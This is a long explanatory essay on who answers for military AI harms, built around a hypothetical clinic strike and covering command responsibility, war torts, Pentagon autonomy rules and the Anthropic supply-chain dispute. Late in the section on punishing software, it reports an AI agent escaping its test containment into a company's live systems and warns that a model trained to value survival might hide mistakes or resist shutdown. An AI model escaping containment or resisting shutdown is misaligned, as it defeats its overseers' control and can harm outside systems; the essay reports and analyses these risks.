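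The second premise is the easiest to attack, because it depends on what people had to foresee. Nobody could foresee a strike on this particular clinic. But if the army makes 3,000 strikes and one in 1,000 hits a protected building, it has a 95% chance of hitting at least one. The colonel and the minister both had that error rate figure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that in civil law people need only foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. A machine's known unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk and no defence. That rule is about compensation rather than guilt, but it makes moral sense too, because a man who fires a rifle over a crowded town can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know whom the bullet would hit.

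### The choice to deploy

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, just like giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home.

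This is a good answer when the people who deploy a system are reckless, but the army in the clinic case tested its software and knew the error rate. For such cases, Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge. Engineers design it to an agreed standard of reliability, called its tolerance level. If a seven-tonne lorry crosses a bridge with a five-tonne limit and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, it may be nobody's fault, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

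A single failure often can't show whether a system met its standard. Suppose the army had accepted hitting one protected building in every 1,000 strikes. After 3,000 strikes, it should expect about three such mistakes, so hitting the clinic wouldn't by itself show that the system had fallen short. Twelve mistakes would be strong evidence that the software was worse than promised or that someone was using it badly. Simpson and Müller conclude that there can be a "blameworthiness" gap, in which people are responsible for running a risk but have done nothing to deserve blame when harm occurs.

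The minister can therefore say that the standard was reasonable, but not that the deaths had nothing to do with her. The standard also needs more justification than a bridge's, because people who use a bridge benefit from it, whereas the patients in the clinic got nothing from the software and never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller recognise this, and treat the fair distribution of risk as the central moral question.

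### Is it worse than an ordinary organisation?

Armies made terrible targeting mistakes long before they had AI, and it was often hard to say who was at fault. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any gap in accountability comes from the choices of institutions, not from the technology. Human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and software can at least record which information it used and which options it rejected. Filler sees no difference between a commander who trusts a recommendation without questioning it and one who orders an attack based on an unverified report.

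The captain's position would be much the same if a human analyst had recommended the clinic as a target. But an investigator could ask the analyst why he mistook ambulances for military vehicles, and might find that he had ignored a map. Replacing him with software removes a person who could have been at fault. It also spreads the decision among the people who chose the training data, set the confidence threshold, bought the system and decided the length of the captain's shift. Each of them may have made a small and reasonable choice.

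If three officials each sign one part of a plan that they know will probably kill civilians, each is responsible, even though the other two signed as well. It is harder to hold each official responsible when each knows only one part of the plan. The person who set the captain's workload may not have known that her screen left out medical sites, and the person who designed the screen may not have known that she would have only 32 seconds. In that case, the main failure was that nobody had the job of putting the two facts together, and whoever should have assigned that job is responsible.

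The comparison with human organisations also weakens the fifth premise. Suppose human analysts would have hit nine protected buildings in the same 3,000 strikes, each time through someone's carelessness, while the software hits three and nobody is to blame. Sparrow's principle seems to favour the analysts, even though they would hit six more buildings and the patients inside would surely prefer that the army use the software. Filler makes a similar point about commanders who choose a less precise human process for the sake of their own moral safety. But this reply succeeds only if the software does make fewer mistakes, and an army can't know that unless it investigates strikes like the one on the clinic and counts them honestly.

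### The moral crumple zone

Somebody usually takes the blame even when responsibility is unclear. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology rather than the person using it.

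One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

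In a more recent example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge. American investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An operator in a crumple zone may have done something wrong and still take far more than their share of the blame.

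After the clinic strike, the army could court-martial the captain, announce that the human safeguard had failed, and keep the same software, screen and workload. This would resemble the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot officer in the F-18 shooting. One way to judge such a case is to ask whether most other trained officers would have approved the same target in the same thirty seconds. If so, punishing the captain does little to prevent another such strike. But if other officers on her shift routinely opened a map of medical sites and she never did, she bears much of the blame.

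### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to prevent gaps in responsibility through design, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people behind it. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it had learned to recognise the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, the targeting software had learned to recognise buildings with many radios and night-time vehicles. It did well in tests because most of those buildings were command posts. To meet the tracking condition, it would have had to withhold its recommendation if everything else had been the same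 but the building had been a clinic. It would not have done so, and therefore failed to track the one fact that should have stopped the strike.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and use who was in a position to be responsible for it. That person need not have been in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot has a duty to check before take-off that the cockpit systems will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skips the check, he is responsible if the systems later prevent him from doing it. If he checks properly but a designer has hidden a flaw, the designer is responsible instead.

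On this view, the thirty seconds matter less than the week before, when the captain should have asked whether the software checked for medical sites. If she asked and the colonel told her that it did, responsibility traces to him, or to the company if the developer had told him so. If the tracing ends with an official who signed a form without understanding it, the condition is not met, because a signature doesn't show that anyone understood the system. Tracing is most useful before deployment, when an army can still refuse to use a system that no one is competent to answer for.

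Meeting both conditions would not make a strike right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad aims. If the colonel didn't care about clinics, software that ignored them would match his wishes.

### The state

Attributing the strike to a state is the easiest part of the legal case. Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility treats the conduct of a state organ as the conduct of the state. An army is a state organ, so the strike is an act of the state, whoever or whatever selected the building. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying on Article 8, which covers private groups acting for a state. The test there is whether the state had "effective control" of the operation. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International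 Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping a rebel group and selecting its targets was not enough. Applying this test to the software of a state's own army would make attribution harder than it needs to be. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) also concludes that military AI raises no unique problems for state responsibility.

The state owes reparations only if the attack attributed to it also broke an international obligation. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a thirty-second review without a list of medical sites probably falls short. The state could then be responsible even if every individual is innocent. But if the checks were adequate and the mistake was reasonable, the attack may have been lawful. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that nobody is liable for unintended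 harm from lawful attacks, however many civilians are hurt, and that international law gives those civilians no individual remedy.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when states fight as a coalition. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, asks which state is accountable, for what and to whom. If one government fired a missile and an ally supplied the data that misled the software, the victims' relatives may find each government blaming the other.

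### What a commander should have known

Convicting a person takes much more. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a prosecutor must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, as well as that the person caused a death. The captain thought she was attacking a command post. She might have been reckless if she knew there was a serious chance it was a clinic and approved the strike anyway, but she could equally have taken only thirty seconds because of automation bias or obedience to a schedule. Carelessness alone is normally not a war crime. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) says a war crime requires a person to act "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly.

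Prosecutors might turn to the colonel under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. How much he had to know depends on the court. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, covers a military commander who knew of the crimes or "should have known" in the circumstances. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a stricter test, "had reason to know". Its trial judges read this phrase as "should have known" in the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić. The appeal judges reversed them in 2004, rejecting a negligence standard and requiring that the commander actually had information available to him that put him on notice of offences.

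| What the colonel had | Blaškić appeal judgment | Article 28 |
|---|---|---|
| A manual giving a general error rate | Almost certainly not enough | Arguable, but weak |
| Unread reports on his desk that officers were knowingly approving strikes on clinics | Enough | Enough |
| No reports, because he had stopped asking for them | Probably not enough | Possibly enough |

Malik and colleagues conclude that knowing what a system could do is not the kind of knowledge the Blaškić judges required. They quote the judgment's remark that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" does not suffice. The judges made that remark about a different charge, ordering a crime, for which they required awareness of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit one. An error rate of one in 1,000 would probably not meet that test either. Very fast software may also produce no warning before the harm occurs.

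A more basic problem, even under the Rome Statute's looser wording, is that command responsibility requires a crime by someone else. If the captain made an honest mistake, she committed none. Calling the software the colonel's subordinate doesn't help. Article 28 refers to crimes by "forces" under a commander's control, which most naturally means people, and software can't form the intent that would make the strike a crime. The doctrine also expects commanders to punish subordinates who commit crimes, and the colonel couldn't punish software.

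A prosecutor would have a better case against him based on his own conduct, because it wouldn't require treating a program as a soldier. If the software had already hit two clinics and he kept it running at the same pace, the prosecutor could argue that he was reckless.

### War torts

Crootof thinks criminal law is the wrong tool for most of these harms. She imagines an autonomous vessel that patrols for enemy warships and torpedoes a cruise ship. Nobody intended the attack or acted recklessly, so nobody is guilty of a war crime, even though the passengers died. A similar problem arose in domestic law when Industrial Revolution machines began accidentally injuring large numbers of strangers. Modern tort law developed in response, and it makes people pay for wrongful harm without treating them as criminals.

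Crootof proposes an international equivalent, which she calls "war torts". These are serious violations of the law of war for which a state must answer whether or not any individual acted wilfully. Tort law suits activities that are useful but dangerous, while criminal law suits things that nobody should do, such as massacres. She expects states to find autonomous weapons too useful to give up. She also argues for strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

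This fits the clinic case well. The relatives would have to show that the strike happened and what harm it did, but they wouldn't need the software's logs or a confession from the colonel. Crootof's later article goes further by treating lawful harm to civilians as part of the same problem, so it would not matter whether the mistake was reasonable.

Getting states to agree is difficult. Crootof notes that governments negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few entered into force. Those treaties mostly concerned accidents in peacetime. A state at war would have to agree to pay its enemy's citizens, and a court or commission would have to establish the facts in a place that might still be under fire.

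### Three remedies

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability at every stage of its life, from research to retirement. That officer must document and accept the system's risks, limits and controls, choose a suitable form of human control, and make sure that users have the right training. Handovers between officers must be in writing. Officers may delegate authority without reducing their own accountability. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires Australia to review whether new weapons are legal.

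In the clinic case, this would direct the investigation away from what the captain did in thirty seconds. Somebody would have had to record that the screen omitted medical sites, or explain why no record existed. The accountable officer might not be the colonel, because the policy assigns accountability for a capability at its present stage and gives capability managers and design authorities as examples. This is useful because such a person, unlike a captain, can change the software.

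But naming an official on a form doesn't give her control. If she is responsible for forty systems she has no time to understand, she is just a more senior crumple zone. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, defend a similar arrangement they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. That is fairer than blaming a captain who never had the choice, but a criminal court couldn't convict someone just for having volunteered.

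It could justify dismissal, though. Filler recalls that the US Navy may remove a captain who was asleep when her ship collided with another, because she was responsible for training the crew and organising the watch. Removing a captain requires much less proof of personal guilt than imprisoning her. The Australian model makes most sense as a rule for dismissal, provided the officer has authority like a captain's, with the power to refuse or suspend the system.

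Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would put more of the responsibility on those who design and authorise a system. Any targeting method must balance missed threats against attacks on innocent people. In Santoro's example, a vague report links a white van to an attack, and somebody has to decide how much suspicion justifies firing at a white van. He thinks this should be decided when the system is designed, rather than by an exhausted soldier in the field. He would then grade responsibility as armies already do for soldiers, by separating honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed good procedures would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault, or than an official who bought the software without checking it.

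This matches the facts of the clinic better than blaming the captain does. If the developer knew that ambulances confused the software and left this out of the manual, the company deserves much of the blame. But Santoro is too optimistic in saying that the legal frameworks for these distinctions already exist. Military justice usually doesn't cover civilian engineers, and supplier contracts may limit what the company owes. Design decisions are also easier to criticise after a disaster, so the engineer should be judged on what she knew, or could have found out, when she made them.

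Strict state liability would help the relatives most, and could also make armies more careful. Suppose the software hits three protected buildings a year, the state owes $10 million for each, and slower review costing $12 million a year would prevent two of the strikes. If the state always pays, slower review saves it $20 million, which is more than the review costs. If the relatives must prove fault and succeed only one time in five, the expected saving falls to $4 million, and a government that looked only at its budget would keep the faster system.

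But a government at war may not care much about $20 million, and the taxpayers who provide it did not choose the target. If payment closed the matter, a government could treat it as the price of hitting a clinic. Strict liability therefore works best alongside the Australian model. The state should pay without waiting to find a culprit, and a named officer with real power over the system should still have to explain what happened and risk losing their job. Criminal trials would remain for people who acted wilfully, though there may be no such person in the clinic case.

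### Why punishing the software is different

The army could delete the targeting software, retrain it or ban it from recommending buildings. These steps might protect patients better than jailing the captain, because a correction can reach every copy of the program at once. But they aren't punishment in the ordinary sense. Sparrow argues that punishment requires the offender to suffer in a way that matters morally, enough that punishing an innocent machine by mistake would be a serious wrong. If a machine could suffer like that, it would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone.

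DeBardeleben (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* without relying on whether machines can suffer. The threat of punishment influences people before they act. The captain knows she could lose her career or her freedom over a careless approval, and that may make her open the map. The software may predict that a wrong recommendation will lead to its deletion, but that does not mean it has a future to protect.

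Engineers could try to give an AI system such a stake by training it to value its own survival, but DeBardeleben warns that it might then hide its mistakes or resist being shut down. People who fear punishment also hide mistakes, but an army that built software that did the same would itself make the next clinic strike harder to investigate.

Blaming the machine also draws attention away from the people who set it up. In July 2026, an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test broke out of its test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each step. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. On the evidence available, the agent was still working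 on the task it had been given.

According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued on 16 November 2026 over this and other alleged attacks, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court will have to consider what the company knew and which precautions it took, just as an inquiry into the clinic would have to ask why the captain had 32 seconds and no map.

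## Who sets the limits on military AI in the United States

A court can ask who was at fault after software picks the wrong building, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the software may do. In the United States, the president, the Pentagon, Congress, the courts and the companies that sell AI each have some say in that. In 2026 they argued about it in public, because Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for two purposes. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains.)

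### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The appropriate level can differ from one weapon to another, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. For example, an officer could meet the requirement by setting careful limits before switching the weapon on.

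The directive is stricter about testing. The department must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and try to fool it. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch it off. This requirement would have helped the officer in the Patriot shootdown of the F-18, who didn't know that an order to get ready would fire a missile.

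Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when the military need is urgent. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. If a weapon ran on a language model, which its maker might replace several times a year, somebody would have to judge whether each new version was different enough to require another review.

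The rules would treat the software at the hypothetical naval base very differently depending on what it did.

| What the software does | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Summarises sensor reports or ranks the commander's options | Not covered, unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Guides a missile to a target that a person selected | Design and testing rules, no senior review |
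| Fires interceptors at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Design and testing rules, no senior review |
| Selects and strikes the neighbour's launch site by itself | Design and testing rules, and senior review twice |
| Launches a cyberattack on the neighbour | Not covered |

The exemption for supervised defences is sensible, because an interceptor would be useless if it had to wait for three officials in Washington. The exclusion of software that isn't a weapon is harder to defend. In the clinic case, the software that recommended the building might fall outside the directive even though the missile was covered. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to such software and call for personnel to use appropriate judgement and care, but they don't require a senior review.

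People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions but keep their basic structure.

The directive is department policy, not a law. A deputy secretary approved it, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but does not give them the power to reject it.

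### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy from several suppliers. The systems they buy must be reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. A person could have this ability without approving any of the system's actions or understanding why it took them, so the standard is lower than most versions of meaningful human control.

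Agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system the military depends on, disable it, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This clearly rules out a remote off switch. How it applies to a language model is less clear, because a supplier can also limit a model by writing a ban into the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. A maker that trains a model to refuse to plan attacks has arguably prevented its use, but the government may have known about the refusals when it bought the model.

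Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. It also doesn't use the phrase "all lawful uses", which came from the Pentagon's contract policy.

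*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the aircraft experiments described earlier, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He approves of the emphasis on a human chain of command, in which commanders answer for how their units use AI. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out, since such a system works only if those in charge respect the institutions meant to check them. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, describing the passages on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

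The memorandum's wording gives some support to the critics. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before that phrase concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken strikes. A commander who bombed a clinic would still answer to superiors under ordinary military law, but the memorandum adds little to that. It also states that nobody can use it to sue the government. In Bovens's terms, the commander has a forum, but its members are higher up in the same branch of government and may have chosen the software.

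The memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review of the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Horowitz notes that an update was already expected and that its value would depend entirely on its contents. The memorandum doesn't order the Pentagon to drop the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a new directive could keep them and still change a great deal, for example by exempting software updates or more weapons from senior review.

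### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

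Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what happened next, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. That month American forces captured Venezuela's president, reportedly with Claude's help, and press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns about the operation with its partner Palantir. Pentagon officials took these concerns as a sign that the company might one day disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

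On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes another threat, that the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets it direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. This was an odd threat to combine with calling the company a security risk, because it implied that the military couldn't do without Claude. Anthropic refused the clause on the 26th.

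On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A company that builds radar parts, for example, could not use Claude to write their software, even if that software had no connection to weapons or citizens' private messages.

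### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Injunction in March, designation set aside on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September, by 2 votes to 1 |

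Anthropic therefore won one case and lost the other. The loss matters more for now because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out. The D.C. judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's reading of the narrower law. Congress had given only the D.C. court the power to review decisions under the broader law.

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the September ruling, and Bot Mutiny sets out the reasoning. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

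Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department couldn't keep using an old version forever. This is a fair description of how language models work. An army that kept today's model for five years would avoid unwanted changes, but its software would soon be much worse than its enemies'.

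The same description fits almost every supplier. Any company that updates its software changes how it works, and could in principle stop it from working. If good intentions don't matter, little in the definition separates Anthropic from an antivirus company, except that Anthropic had openly refused some uses. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", it covers only deliberate subversion and deceit, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and risking the label.

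Katsas's reading still has some merit. A well-meaning supplier can leave soldiers without working software mid-operation, just as a saboteur can. Congress also wrote "any person" into the 2018 law, whereas the older law refers to an adversary. It is less clear that the Pentagon had to go so far. Officials could have banned Claude from targeting systems and left it in accounting software, but the majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over examining each contractor's uses.

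Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety, which the First Amendment protects. The majority agreed that these statements were protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The department had given the company no hearing before excluding it, but the judges held that a later chance to respond was enough. The department had sent its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request for reconsideration on 3 June.

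The label stays in place while the appeals continue, and both cases could take years. After the ruling, Anthropic's options included asking the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to hear the case. The courts in the two cases decided what a supply chain risk is, and did not have to decide whether the military may use AI in autonomous weapons or whether that would be wise.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

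The government's case starts with accountability to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget or impeach a secretary, but the public can't dismiss Amodei. A company that makes missiles doesn't pick their targets. If each AI supplier wrote its own rules of war, the army's options would depend partly on which firm had won the latest contract. Officials may also know things about a threat that they can't tell a supplier.

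The timing of a refusal matters too. The commander at the naval base has eight minutes. If the contract bans "lethal autonomous warfare", somebody has to know whether the ban covers interceptors that fire by themselves at what might be a crewed aircraft, and the commander can't call the company to ask. Even a remote chance that the software will refuse at that moment could make it useless, because a cautious officer would have to plan without it.

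On the other side, suppliers are not obliged to sell. Anthropic stated its two limits openly in its contracts, and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor that had none. A supplier may also know better than its customer what its product can't do. Researchers have received different advice about nuclear weapons from the same language models after changing the order of the options or the language of the question. An engineer who has seen such results has good reason to say that a model isn't fit to choose whom to kill.

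It would also be unfair to blame suppliers for bad outcomes while forbidding them to refuse. If Santoro is right that developers share responsibility for design faults they know about, a developer has to be free to decline a use it thinks is unsafe. Otherwise it could be blamed, like the captain who approved the clinic strike, for a decision it had little power to change.

"All lawful uses" is also a weaker promise than it sounds. Executive branch lawyers first decide what is lawful, and no American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. Much of the detailed restriction comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that accepts all lawful uses therefore agrees in advance to whatever later rules allow, and it may already depend on the income when the rules change.

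The government's argument is strongest when a system is already in service. A company that could change or switch off software during a war would have a power that no one elected it to hold, so the memorandum's ban on secret modifications is reasonable. The supplier's argument is stronger before the contract is signed. If the two sides can't agree then, the Pentagon can use another supplier, as Nguyen and Horowitz report it did. The exclusion of Anthropic went further, because it also affected the company's dealings with other businesses. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

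Buying from several suppliers should make any single refusal less dangerous. Suppose the military uses three models and each supplier has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in 8,000 (0.05³). The actual chance is probably higher, because the decisions are unlikely to be independent. A scandal over one autonomous weapon could lead employees at all three companies to demand the same ban.

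Refusal by private companies is an awkward way to limit the military. If one company refuses and its competitors don't, the military gets the same ability from them. If all of them refuse, a few executives have in effect made national policy. Refusal may still do some good by forcing a disagreement into the open, where elected politicians have to deal with it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that the authority to set these limits belongs with Congress. He wants lawmakers to put the memorandum's main elements into law, including the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and to pay for independent testing.

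### What Congress has written

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress set out a policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", and the checking of messages from those in command so that a crew can tell a real order from a false one.

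This is firmer than the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, because it is in a statute and a president can't withdraw it alone. But it only states policy, with no penalty or enforcement procedure. Its principle of human action also applies only after a president has decided, so, like the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, it doesn't cover software that assesses warnings or ranks options.

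A newer effort concerns conventional weapons. Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and authorises spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version of the fiscal 2027 bill on 16 June 2026. The bill includes provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, which the Arms Control Association covered in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that people keep authority over the lethal use of force.

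If such a rule were written into law, the Pentagon could no longer remove it by rewriting a directive. How much the law restrained anyone would depend on what it required. The captain in the clinic case had full authority over the strike and spent thirty seconds on the decision, so a law that required only authority would have permitted everything that went wrong. To change the result, the law would have to address what she could see on her screen, how long she had to decide, or how many targets the colonel could send her in a shift.

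A rule about lethal force could also miss mission planning. If software chooses the route, the hour and the weapons for a raid, people may keep authority over every shot and still have few good choices left. Planning software isn't normally a weapon, so the 2023 directive doesn't cover it. A law could close that gap by requiring staff to record which parts of a plan came from AI and who checked them. Keeping these records would take less work than approving every step, and it would give investigators somewhere to start.

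The House of Representatives passed its own version of the bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate committee released a text negotiated from the House and Senate versions (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass that text and send it to the president. Kelly's provision will become law only if the final version includes it.

Congress is pushing for more autonomy as well as for limits on it. The House of Representatives' negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, on how autonomously unmanned ships must be able to operate, and on army-style formations built around drones. Some of this is easy to reconcile with human control, since shooting down a small drone resembles firing an interceptor. But the members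 voting on the bill often want both to keep people in charge of lethal force and to have more machines that can fight without them.

The annual defence bill gives Congress some leverage. A president can't strike out one limit on AI and sign the rest, so he would have to veto the whole bill to block it. Trump vetoed one in December 2020 over other matters, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

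## How secrecy keeps legislatures and courts from reviewing machine decisions

Congress can pass laws limiting military AI, but much of the evidence about whether the armed forces obey them is secret. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, calls the problem a "double black box". Secrecy hides a decision from outsiders, and the opacity of an AI system hides the reasons for its recommendations even from the officials who rely on it. A legislator with access to secrets can normally ask an official why she chose one target over another. If the official followed an AI recommendation, the legislator may learn that nobody in the agency knows the reason.

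Deeks argues in Just Security, without accusing officials of bad faith, that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink because few people with a different point of view see the work.

### One recommendation and its reviewers

Suppose an AI system at a US military cyber unit recommends attacking the computers that a foreign navy uses to manage its supplies. The two countries are not at war. The system estimates a 96% chance that the attack will stay inside the navy's network, and an officer approves it after four minutes. The attacking software then automatically selects which machines to infect. It reaches a civilian port and stops the cranes for nine days, delaying food and medicine.

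The unit's lawyers should see the plan first. They could demand the test results, the training data and the basis for the 96%. But a contractor may hold the training data, or nobody may have kept a list of it, and the 96% may have no written explanation. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025), argues that AI shifts power from lawyers to engineers. An engineer who decides how heavily the system weighs civilian delays against military gains has made a legal judgement, perhaps without realising it. Government lawyers have already struggled with simpler software. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some surveillance tools worked and then misdescribed them to the court that supervises them.

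After the cranes stop, an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could question the officer and collect the files. The files would probably show when the officer approved the attack, but they might not show what was on the screen. If the developer had since updated the model, running it again could give a different answer. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs, and the legislative news site Legis1 reports that the Trump administration fired several in January 2025. A bill from June 2026 would give the intelligence agencies' inspector general stronger law-enforcement powers, but the inspector general still could not recover logs that nobody kept.

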